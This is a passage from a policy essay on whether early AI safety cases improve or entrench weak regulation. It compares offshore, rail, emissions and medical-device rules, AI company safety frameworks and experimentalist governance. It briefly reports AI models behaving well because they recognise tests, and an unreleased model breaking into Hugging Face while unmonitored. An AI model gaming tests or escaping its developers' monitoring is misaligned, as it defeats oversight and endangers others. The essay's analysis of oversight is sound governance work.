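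The evidence against safety cases is not much better. An inquiry such as Haddon-Cave's can show in detail how one safety case failed, but governments hold such inquiries after accidents, so they don't examine the safety cases of aircraft that never crashed. Confirmation bias is well established in psychology, but it can also affect someone who fills in a checklist or a list of hazards. Researchers would have to compare the methods to find out whether safety cases make it worse.

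Leveson points out that civil aviation has one of the best accident records and relies on prescriptive rules. The Military Aviation Authority describes the same industry as using the principles of safety cases, with separate arguments from the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline, so it and Leveson disagree about what counts as a safety case. Leveson's 2011 paper also said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* says this statement attracted particular attention. But drilling for oil at sea may be more dangerous than flying, whatever the rules. Leveson later called it "dicey at best" to tie countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety.

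Her practical objection about staffing is stronger. By her 2014 figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained people overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She therefore expected an American safety case regime to leave the industry without adequate oversight. Frontier AI regulators would have far fewer companies to oversee, but AI models are harder to understand than oil rigs.

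Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation based on historical precedent to safety cases. That works best where engineers have learned from many past failures, but frontier AI has few precedents for the worst risks. Habli and colleagues suggest a way to test the opposite view, that safety cases help most with new kinds of system. Researchers would compare a safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that an existing aviation software standard requires. They would ask which gave engineers a better understanding of the hazards, and then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues think it plausible that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to the safety of wheel-braking software but would improve the safety of software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground.

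A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a study ended, but a regulator could test for false assurance in an afternoon. It could give two groups of officials the same flawed evidence about an imaginary model, presented to one group as a safety case and to the other as plain test reports, and ask both how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the group with the safety case were more confident that the model was safe but no better at finding the flaw, the format would be misleading them.

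### Labels, rival risk cases and lists of doubts

Governments could require developers to label early safety cases as not fit to rely on, in line with Buhl and colleagues' advice to decision-makers. In the invented example, a label would help if it convinced the board that staff could write a favourable safety case for most dangerous models. The board would then leave its estimate at about 9% and hold the model back. But readers must notice the label and take it seriously. BAE Systems' reports in effect had labels, because they marked the unresolved hazards "Open", many with a recommendation for further work, but the customer accepted the reports anyway. People also drop qualifications when they repeat a result. Baily, for example, presented HSE's forecast of a fall in offshore risk as something already achieved.

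A separate team could improve the evidence by writing a rival risk case, which argues that the system is unsafe. (Haddon-Cave uses "Risk Case" differently, to mean a renamed safety case that the organisation still writes for itself.) Matthew Squair (2014), an engineer who took part in the *NYTimes* thread, wanted "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and said he would trust safety cases more if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe.

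Suppose the rival team in the example exposes three quarters of the dangerous models that have favourable safety cases, and never calls a safe one dangerous. If the team finds no problem with a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 9% to about 2.4%, and the board can reasonably release it. The team has to expose nearly half of those dangerous models to get the chance below 5%. A rival team with a week, no access to the model and a fee from the developer probably wouldn't manage that, and its failure to find anything might reassure the board even more. Even a good rival team could leave the board with two persuasive documents and no way to tell which is right.

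It would take less work to make authors list their own reasons for doubt, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. Such a list shows a reviewer where to start, and a company that has written down a problem can't easily claim later that nobody knew of it. But authors can list only the doubts they have thought of, and may leave out the most embarrassing. They can also bury a serious doubt among many trivial ones. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so authors should at least say which doubt would be most likely to change the decision.

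### Who would rely on an early AI safety case

Without safety cases, people would still judge a model's safety, perhaps from a system card, the company's reputation or the lack of serious incidents so far. A safety case does harm only if it makes them more confident than those sources would, or leads them to stop investigating.

A company's board would be the most direct user of a safety case. Even if the safety case carried a label warning against relying on it, board members would still have to decide whether to release the model, and the label wouldn't give them another basis for that decision. With a launch date approaching, they may treat the warning as a formality. The label would be more effective if it came with a rule, such as requiring the board to record its reasons for release without citing the safety case.

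Most customers would never open the safety case, so they would never see its label. They might hear from a salesperson that the company had filed a safety case with the government, and take this to mean that officials had found the model safe. Most of the offshore workers surveyed in Britain found the requirement for an accepted safety case reassuring, although many misunderstood what a safety case was. A regulator could forbid companies to mention an early filing in their advertising, which would probably protect customers better than any wording inside the document.

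In court, a developer might present its safety case as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. According to Habli and colleagues, supporters claim that safety cases offer a robust way to establish due diligence. Labelling the safety case unreliable could then hurt the company, because opposing lawyers would ask why it released a model based on that argument. That risk might make executives more careful, or it might lead lawyers to remove every frank admission before filing. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by specifying that a filed safety case doesn't prove the developer took care, and that listing doubts in it doesn't by itself count against the developer. Courts could still consider what the company knew and did.

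Ministers are likely to read only a summary, and they have reasons to want good news. After an incident, a minister could truthfully tell the legislature that every frontier developer had submitted a safety case, even if officials had doubts about every case. A label on each document would do little to prevent this. Officials could instead give the minister the number of serious objections that developers had not answered, and publish the same figure.

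## Whether weak first requirements tighten or become permanent

Publishing a count of unanswered objections helps only if somebody then demands better safety cases. Otherwise, every later round repeats the faults of the first, and the weak requirement becomes entrenched. A requirement can also last because it works, so the concern is with requirements that remain in force after the people applying them know the requirements are too weak.

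The simplest way for a weak requirement to become permanent is through precedent. Once a regulator has accepted a safety case with a certain gap, the next company can fairly ask why it should fail for the same gap. Companies and their consultants then spread the gap by copying whatever passed, whether or not the argument fits their own system. They also train staff and build software around the existing procedure, and reviewers learn its forms. A better procedure would make some of this work worthless. Firms that already comply may also defend the rule politically, since a stricter one would cost them money and the present one may keep out smaller rivals.

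Other pressures push towards stricter rules. An accident can embarrass a government into acting. Reviewers learn which arguments are empty, though this matters only if someone who can change the rules listens to them. A leading firm that already does more than the law requires may want its rivals bound to do the same. A legislature can also schedule a revision in advance instead of waiting for an accident.

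### British offshore rules after the first round

Britain changed its offshore rules three times after the first round of safety cases, and it is hard to tell which changes made them stricter.

In 1996 Britain required an independent and competent person to verify the safety-critical parts of each offshore installation, replacing an older certificate of fitness. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* tried to compare the costs and benefits of the two systems. The researchers found too little cost data and could not separate the effect of verification from that of other changes, so they relied on interviews. The Key Programme 3 inspections give some reason to doubt how much verification achieved, because operators were still using unmeasurable standards, and a verifier can't do much with those.

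The 2005 regulations, in force from April 2006, stopped requiring operators to resubmit safety cases every three years. Each installation now had one safety case for its whole life. The operator had to review it thoroughly every five years and get HSE's acceptance before making any significant change. According to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2020), the operator of a typical production platform might have made 16 submissions over 25 years under the old rules and would make 6 under the new ones. HSE wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens and move staff from assessing documents to inspecting platforms.

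This loosened the requirements on paper, but it may still have made platforms safer, since inspectors had found problems that reviewers could hardly have seen in a document. In the first round, some safety cases for new designs had arrived too late for HSE's comments to matter, so operators now had to notify it of a design much earlier. But fewer submissions also meant less practice, and companies had expected to do more of their own analysis each time they resubmitted.

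The 2015 change followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, which killed eleven workers. The European Union responded with a directive that drew on the British rules, and Britain then had to adjust those rules to match it. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) puts the one-off cost to operators at about £43 million. The people HSE consulted thought the change had improved the treatment of environmental risks but had not specifically raised the level of safety protection. Some said their safety cases had grown because the directive prescribed more of the contents. So Britain's rules became more demanding without any clear gain in workers' safety, perhaps because the earlier rules already covered most of what the directive required.

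Scheduled reviews did little to tighten Britain's offshore safety case rules. British law requires a review of such regulations at least every five years, but the Health and Safety Executive published its first review of the 2005 rules in 2020. By then they applied only to internal waters such as estuaries, where nobody was operating an installation.

### Cars and trains

European limits on car exhaust show that one part of a rule can tighten while another stays weak. Between 2000 and 2014 the EU cut the limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre, a fall of 84%. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. Over that period officials left an undemanding laboratory test in place, and manufacturers designed cars to pass it.

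In September 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. European officials were already working on a road test, and from September 2017 new car models had to pass one, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. METR has repeatedly objected to Anthropic's reports on the grounds that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, which is much the same weakness. A regulator could lower the permitted rate of bad behaviour every year and still not learn how such a model behaves outside tests.

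Britain tightened its rail safety case requirements but replaced them six years later. It had introduced them in 1994, when it was privatising the railways. Railtrack owned the track and reviewed the safety cases of the train companies, its customers, while HSE reviewed Railtrack's own. In October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another, killing 31 people. New regulations in 2000 gave HSE the job of accepting the train companies' safety cases too. Lord Cullen's inquiry then heard the complaints about consultants' paperwork and superficial audits that Haddon-Cave later recalled. In 2006 Britain replaced safety cases with certificates based on each company's arrangements for managing safety.

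The change also carried out a European directive meant to give railways in different countries common rules, so it wasn't necessarily a judgment against safety cases. Companies still had to show a regulator how they controlled risks, so people who had written or reviewed safety cases during the requirement's twelve years could presumably still use much of what they had learned.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

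The clearest example of entrenchment is 510(k), the route by which most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one, and the chain can end in a device sold before 1976 that nobody had systematically tested for safety.

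Here precedent is written into the law. This can let risk build up unnoticed. Suppose each new device is 5% riskier than the one before, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice. The tenth new device would be 63% riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every reviewer made a defensible decision. Risk could build up in the same way if an AI developer asks only whether each new model behaves about as well as its predecessor.

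A recalled product can also remain an indirect basis for clearing new ones. Boston Scientific recalled a surgical mesh called ProteGen in 1999, but FDA had already cleared another company's mesh partly because it resembled ProteGen, and later products relied on that second mesh for their own clearance.

The Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, reviewed the 510(k) route in 2011 at FDA's request. It concluded that 510(k) could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the legal standard was equivalence to an existing device, and it recommended replacing the route. It lacked the information to tell whether the devices on sale were unsafe, and did not claim that they were. FDA responded that it did not think the route should be abolished, and the route is still in use. Manufacturers also opposed abolition. They had built their products and plans around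 510(k), and many devices would have faced a longer and more expensive review without it.

FDA has tightened requirements for particular products. In 2016 it moved mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina into the strictest device class, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining products off the market. It also tightened requirements for infusion pumps by introducing safety cases, which gave reviewers a better argument to assess. But manufacturers submitted the safety cases as part of a 510(k) application, so the legal test was still whether the pump was equivalent to an older one. Only Congress could change that test, though FDA could improve the evidence by issuing guidance.

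### Safety cases that hospitals don't write

England has required clinical safety cases for health software since about 2009. One standard covers the manufacturer, and a second covers the hospital or other health service that deploys the software. Both organisations have to keep a hazard log and write a safety case, and a qualified clinician has to oversee the work.

Many health services have not produced all the required documents. Oskrochi and colleagues (2025) used freedom-of-information requests to ask NHS organisations in England which of their digital products had them, and found that most of the products lacked a full set. A missing document doesn't show that the software is dangerous, and some organisations may just keep poor records. But the requirement has existed for about sixteen years, so inexperience is no longer a good excuse for the gaps.

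This failure differs from that of the 510(k) route because the written standard is fairly demanding, but the habit of ignoring it has lasted. No outside body has to accept a hospital's safety case before staff start using the software, so a hospital can operate without one. When hospitals don't write safety cases, nobody learns much from the requirement. A filing requirement for AI could fail in the same way if the regulator never asked for missing documents.

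### What Anthropic strengthened and dropped

AI companies' safety frameworks have changed much faster than any of these rules, mostly because a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current in early December. The main changes went in both directions:

| Subject | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Change |
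|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is below a danger threshold | Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough below (October 2024) | More like a safety case |
| Longest gap between full assessments | Three months | Six months (October 2024) | Loosened |
| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | Implied for all models | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations (February 2026) | Mostly dropped |
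| Argument that risks from automated AI research are acceptable | Anthropic would write one | Recommended for the whole industry (February 2026) | Dropped as a commitment of its own |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher levels, but never fully defined | Recommended for the whole industry (February 2026) | Loosened |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months (February 2026) | Added |
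| Staff who see the unredacted risk report | All with regular clearance | At least 200 (July 2026) | Loosened |

Some of the changes came from experience with the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month interval had made teams test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly or improving their methods, and tests fixed in advance could miss new risks. These are good reasons, but a company can usually find good reasons to change a rule it finds inconvenient.

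The pause commitment matters more. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that there was always an exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The commitment had therefore already weakened before Anthropic dropped it.

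Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. By then its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that the company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

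Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. Their view is reasonable given Anthropic's position in 2026, but it is also an argument against relying on voluntary promises.

Anthropic's old policy also required an affirmative case about misaligned models once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule out. Only two weeks later, it dropped the commitment. Anthropic had published a sabotage report on the model anyway, and its new policy requires regular risk reports. The company therefore kept writing the documents, and arguably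 wrote more of them, but gave up the rule that would have required a satisfactory argument.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is conditional. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could automate the work of top research teams, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic promises no delay if a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

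On 30 November 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. The policy required neither step, and Anthropic could stop going beyond it whenever it liked. This differs from the case of diesel cars, where the written standard was stricter than what happened on the road.

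The shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. This is weak evidence against the idea that waiting would hurt any company, though six weeks is a short time.

Amodei also wants the rules to bind Anthropic's rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Nolan reports that he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one, while Anthropic would try a 14-day wait by itself. A firm may ask for a law several times stricter than its own practice because it is sincere about the collective problem or because it expects to cope with the law more easily than its competitors would, and either motive could lead to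 tighter rules.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an outside commentary on that first version, supports tying decisions to tests announced in advance but expresses hope for lower thresholds in the finished version. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out releasing a model that reached the "High" threshold until the company had sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reached "Critical", it also required safeguards during development. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is close to Anthropic's old exception.

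The largest tightening came after an accident. During a test in the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and the growing cyber abilities of its Astra model as signs of rising risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company decided to rewrite the framework and made monitoring compulsory when its more capable models undergo reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it had not been monitoring it. Rules made after accidents tend to address the failure that has just happened, and this one does too.

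OpenAI did not move its "Critical" threshold when Astra reached it, and its *Path to Astra* accepted that the model needed stronger safeguards. Later in September, on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star". Developers would have to make the safety argument during training rather than at release, as some safety engineers had wanted, but OpenAI presented the proposal as early guidelines while it worked on a framework. Google DeepMind made a similar move in 2025, when it planned to review safety cases for large internal deployments.

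Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own promises without adding risk reports like Anthropic's. OpenAI's changes in 2026 mostly did the opposite, but one company is weak evidence of what others will do.

The general form of these policies has changed less than the promises in them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies of twelve companies share several parts, including a section on how the company will update the policy. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep a separate document for legal compliance, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. Publishing a framework was thus voluntary at first and is now a legal duty. A company that has already organised its compliance around frameworks has some reason to oppose a further duty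 to argue that each model is safe enough.

### Why these cases give no base rate

Counting the outcomes of these cases would not give a reliable estimate of the chance of entrenchment in the break-even example, because the cases are not a random sample. They are well known, usually because of an accident or an official inquiry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 weak requirements tighten after a famous accident, while 80 stay weak and only five of those attract any attention. Someone who collects the famous cases will find 25, 20 of which tightened, and conclude that 80% of weak requirements tighten, when the true figure is 20%.

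The cases also aren't independent. HSE ran both the offshore and the rail systems, the EU's offshore directive drew on Britain's rules, and AI companies copied one another. Some cases are also hard to classify as tightening or not. The 2005 offshore rules loosened the duty to submit documents so that more resources could go to inspection, and the car limits tightened while the test stayed the same.

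A regulator that receives only documents may not find out that its standard is weak. Car rules improved in practice once officials measured exhaust on the road, and HSE discovered how badly some operators maintained their platforms only when it sent people to look. A regulator also needs the power to act on what it finds. FDA could ask for better evidence but could not change the test that Congress had set, which suggests keeping the details of an AI safety case out of the statute. In English hospitals, the problem seems to be that nobody will insist on the standard that already exists.

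Company frameworks have the opposite problem from the 510(k) route. They are so easy to change that a company can drop a strong promise just before it becomes burdensome. A law would make that harder, but it would also make a bad rule harder to fix. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by writing into law only the duty to submit a safety case and report what happened afterwards, and letting the regulator revise what the safety case must contain. They could also specify that having a safety case accepted one year gives a company no right to have the same argument accepted the next. That would block the mechanism that has kept 510(k) in place, though companies would complain, with some justification, that they could no longer tell in advance what would be accepted.

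## Provisional rules and experimentalist governance

A regulator that is free to revise what a safety case must contain still has to decide when to revise it, and on what evidence. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, describe a method for this that they found across the European Union, in fields from drug authorisation to maritime safety. They call it experimentalist governance. A later paper of theirs, *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011), divides it into four parts:

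1. Central and local bodies, together with outsiders who have a stake, set provisional goals and choose measures of progress.
2. The local bodies pursue the goals in whatever way they think best.
3. In return, they report regularly and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of bodies using other methods.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in the light of the comparison.

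European water law gives an example of a provisional goal. In 2000, one directive replaced seven detailed ones and gave governments until 2015 to achieve "good" water status, which they had to work out how to measure along the way. National water officials soon set up a forum, which the directive had not mentioned, to share what they were learning. "Safe enough" is at least as vague a goal for AI as "good" status is for water. But the local bodies in Sabel and Zeitlin's European examples are mostly national ministries and regulators, which have less reason than rival AI companies to hide information from one another.

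Self-regulation is only partly experimentalist. An AI company often revises the provisional goals in its safety framework, but it decides on the revisions alone, and nobody requires it to compare its results with its rivals'. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and close supervision. Both may learn from this, but the rules for everyone else may not change.

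In ordinary delegated rule-making, a legislature sets a goal, an agency fills in the details, and the legislature and the courts check whether the agency followed its instructions. Sabel and Zeitlin object that this works only if somebody knows the goal well enough to give precise instructions, or at least to recognise success. Where nobody does, they would hold people to account by making them explain their choices to others who know enough to judge the explanation. A developer's safety case is an explanation of this kind, written for a regulator to judge.

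### Norwegian offshore oil

Experimentalist regulation is meant for situations in which neither the firm nor the regulator can list the dangers in advance, let alone give their probabilities. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen 2015; journal version 2018) gives the example of the Gulf of Mexico, which had about 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 of the hot, high-pressure type that blew out under the Deepwater Horizon. Records of past failures could not show whether the chance of a blowout in such a well was closer to one in 50,000 or one in 41, because they left out information needed to tell which wells were comparable. Someone estimating the risk from a new AI model has the same difficulty in deciding which earlier models to count.

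Sabel and colleagues studied Norway, where many people regard the Petroleum Safety Authority as a world leader in offshore regulation. The authority sets general requirements and lets operators decide how to meet them. It issues an "acknowledgement of compliance" instead of a permit, and refuses to endorse any technical solution, because firms might then stop looking for a better one. Since 2001 it has also published a yearly report on risk across the industry. When a survey of seven operators in 2006 found that 18% of the double barriers around production wells were impaired, the authority added the condition of wells to the report.

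The industry's work on gas leaks came closest to the full method. Firms had recorded larger leaks since 1996, and the number fell during two projects between 2003 and 2008 but then rose again. A new project examined 33 leaks and found that people working on the equipment had caused about 60% of them, and faulty equipment only 20%. Most of the human errors had happened during preparation for the work, for instance when someone used an out-of-date drawing. A single company with three or four leaks would have had trouble seeing this pattern. The trade association then wrote common guidance and a standard questionnaire for later investigations.

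But companies did not have to use the questionnaire or act on anyone else's findings. Some kept their managers out of the discussions because they feared for their reputations or trade secrets. The authority's close supervision of individual operators had not taught companies enough either. In May 2010 gas surged up a well at the Gullfaks field, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. The communication failures behind it closely resembled those behind another near miss, at Snorre A in 2004. Sabel and colleagues conclude that the authority needed to organise learning across the whole industry, but they leave open whether Norway would do so.

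Sabel and colleagues also cite a study by the economist Lori Bennear of rules in Massachusetts and 13 other states that made firms plan how to reduce toxic releases. Bennear found that releases fell by 30%, but that the effect lasted only six years. Sabel and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any duty to carry out the plans and report the results. A law requiring safety cases without follow-up reports might similarly produce rapid improvement at first and very little afterward.

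### How rarely regulators plan to learn

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that update old rules as knowledge improves. They examined 32 initiatives, some of which covered many rules. To count as planned adaptation, an initiative needed a prior commitment to reconsider a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. Only five qualified: those on air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

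For more than half of the 32, the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they affected the substance of the rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects without changing the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

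McCray and colleagues could only conjecture why planned adaptation is so rare. Officials find it hard to enforce a rule that may soon disappear, don't want to look inconsistent, and have small budgets that new rules already strain. Firms may prefer a bad rule that doesn't change to a better one that disrupts their plans, and campaigners may fear that firms would outspend them every time a rule came up for review.

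Where planned adaptation did exist, someone outside the agency had usually imposed it. Congress, for instance, ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency missed the schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. It had still changed the standard for airborne particles three times since 1980, moving from visible smoke to the much finer particles that do more harm. Congress also paid for research aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think a planned review creates demand for such research, since few people will fund studies of a question officials regard as closed.

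All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who changed the rule. An AI law could copy this by having a research body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, report on how well safety cases are working and a regulator decide what to change.

### Six ways to keep a rule provisional

The bluntest way to make a rule provisional is an expiry date, or sunset clause, after which the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes sunset clauses for a different purpose, to stop governments abusing their power to demand reports from AI companies. A legislature may renew a weak rule without reviewing it, or deadlock and let a good one lapse. It would be safer for only the required contents of a safety case to expire, while the duty to file one stays in permanent law.

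Scheduled review is a gentler approach, and British offshore law requires it for safety cases. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, operators must review a safety case every five years, consider new knowledge, consult the workforce's safety representatives and send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. The regulator can also order a review if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation. But HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) says that the regulator acknowledges the summary and considers it for inspection, but does not accept or assess the review itself. A careless review could therefore go unnoticed until an inspector asked about it.

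The government must also review the regulations themselves every five years. The 2015 regulations gave the industry three years to adapt, and 320 installations did so. When HSE gathered evidence for the first review in July 2019, companies had between one and four years' experience of the new rules. Officials and companies agreed that they would need at least five years' experience to judge the effects. The review therefore dealt mainly with the changeover, but it still recommended keeping the regulations, which shows that a review held too early can endorse a rule before anyone knows whether it works.

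A regulator can also raise the minimum content of a safety case on a published timetable. The first safety cases might need only a clear scope and argument, while later ones would also have to include how the company's earlier predictions turned out. Companies may treat the minimum as all they need to do, or they may pad their safety cases if the regulator demands evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

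A public register of unresolved issues would show how long each objection had gone unanswered and which companies it applied to. Companies would argue over the wording, and reviewers might avoid opening an issue to escape the argument. Some issues would also be too dangerous to describe. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule for decision records that would also suit a register: officials may classify a record's content but never the fact that it exists.

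The law can also ensure that filing a weak safety case gives a company no legal protection. Norwegian operators remain liable for damage even if they followed the official guidance. This gives them a reason to go beyond the minimum, but Sabel and colleagues report that Norway's liability rules have not had the results economists expected. Such rules would probably do less to prevent AI catastrophes, which could cost far more than any company could pay.

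Sabel and Zeitlin rely most on a "penalty default", a harsh rule that takes effect if the parties fail to agree on a better one. The rule need not be good, as long as everyone fears it. For example, when talks with electricity companies and regulators stalled at a forum in Florence, the European Commission threatened to apply competition law, which could leave the obstructive parties worse off than a compromise would. In an AI law, the default might bar developers from releasing new frontier models until the industry and the regulator have agreed on what a safety case must contain.

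Such a threat works only if companies believe it. Suppose agreeing would cost a company $100 million and the default would cost $2 billion. The company should agree if it sees more than a 5% chance that the government will carry out the threat. But a minister about to halt a whole industry will be tempted to grant an extension, and after one extension companies will expect another. The default would also hurt some companies more than others. A company with nothing ready to release might obstruct the talks to bring about a freeze that stopped the market leader.

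### Three rounds for frontier AI

Some proposals for governing AI already take a staged approach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes adding requirements as models become more capable. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with disclosure by a single company, then move to contracts that let an outsider stop a project, and then to law. They coded fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

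An experimentalist version would also need tests of whether the reviewers were ready for the next stage, and these would have to be set in advance. The following design is only an illustration.

| Round | What the regulator does | Evidence needed to move on | If the evidence does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filing with comments (six months) | Comments privately on each safety case | Two teams working separately find mostly the same flaws | One six-month extension, then round 2 with hired outside reviewers |
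| 2. Advisory review (nine months) | Publishes its findings, but the company may release the model anyway | Claims the reviewers doubted prove false more often than claims they accepted | The regulator may refuse a safety case with an obvious fatal gap, but may not approve any |
| 3. Approval | Decides whether the company may release the model | The round 2 test, repeated every year | The regulator loses the power to approve but can still refuse |

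The test in the first round uses a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 flaws and the other 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is

(12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, so they have probably missed about one. If they had only 3 in common, the estimated total would be 40, which means they would have found 19, missed about 21, and not be ready to publish findings. Greenwell and colleagues' two readers found 29 flaws in the aircraft-spacing case, which contained about 68 by the same method. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but real teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate.

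For the second test, each safety case would include four predictions that could be checked within three months, such as how often users would get past a safeguard. At 30 safety cases a year, the regulator would have 60 predictions after six months and all their results after nine. If reviewers doubted 20 of them and 10 of those proved false, while only 4 of the 40 they accepted did, the failure rates would be 50% and 10%, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. If the two rates were about the same, the reviews would add nothing, and the regulator should not get the power to approve models. Even a good score would show only that reviewers can judge claims that can be checked quickly, not that they can judge the risk of rare catastrophes.

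If a company withheld its results, the law could bar it from releasing its next model until it reported them. If the reviewers failed the test, they would still be able to refuse safety cases but not approve them. It is easier to recognise that an argument is missing than that it is sound, and officials who can't approve a safety case can't give a model the state's endorsement. However, poor reviewers might still hold back harmless models.

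Under the schedule, the regulator would reach the third round in 15 months at the earliest. That is quick for a regulator but slow for the industry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after it rated GPT-6 Astra. A company that released a model every two months would release seven before approval began, and 30 in the five years between reviews. When *Domestic frontier AI regulation* was written in 2024, it seemed reasonable to expect each company to manage only one or two frontier training runs a year.

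Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. A regulator could use these figures to set the length of its rounds. If checking a model takes longer than replacing it, comments will arrive too late to change that model, though they can still improve the next safety case.

One of those seven models might also be too dangerous to treat as practice, so the regulator could move each risk through the rounds separately. If a developer rated a model at its own highest danger level for cyberattacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the power to refuse could apply to that risk immediately, while reviewers were still commenting privately on others. This would give untested reviewers real power, which the three rounds are supposed to avoid, but otherwise a dangerous model could be released because the regulator did not yet have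 the power to refuse it. Lawmakers would do better to set in advance the danger level that triggers this power. Stock exchanges similarly set in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so that nobody has to decide during a panic.

### Objections and replies

The hardest objection to answer is that experimentalist governance needs a regulator that can already compare firms' methods and revise its rules intelligently, but the first safety cases are supposed to build that ability. Norway's experience gives some support to this objection. Its regulator was independent, flexible and widely admired, but according to Sabel and colleagues, its intermittent demands for improvement apparently contributed to a series of flawed reforms at the major firms, which created new risks.

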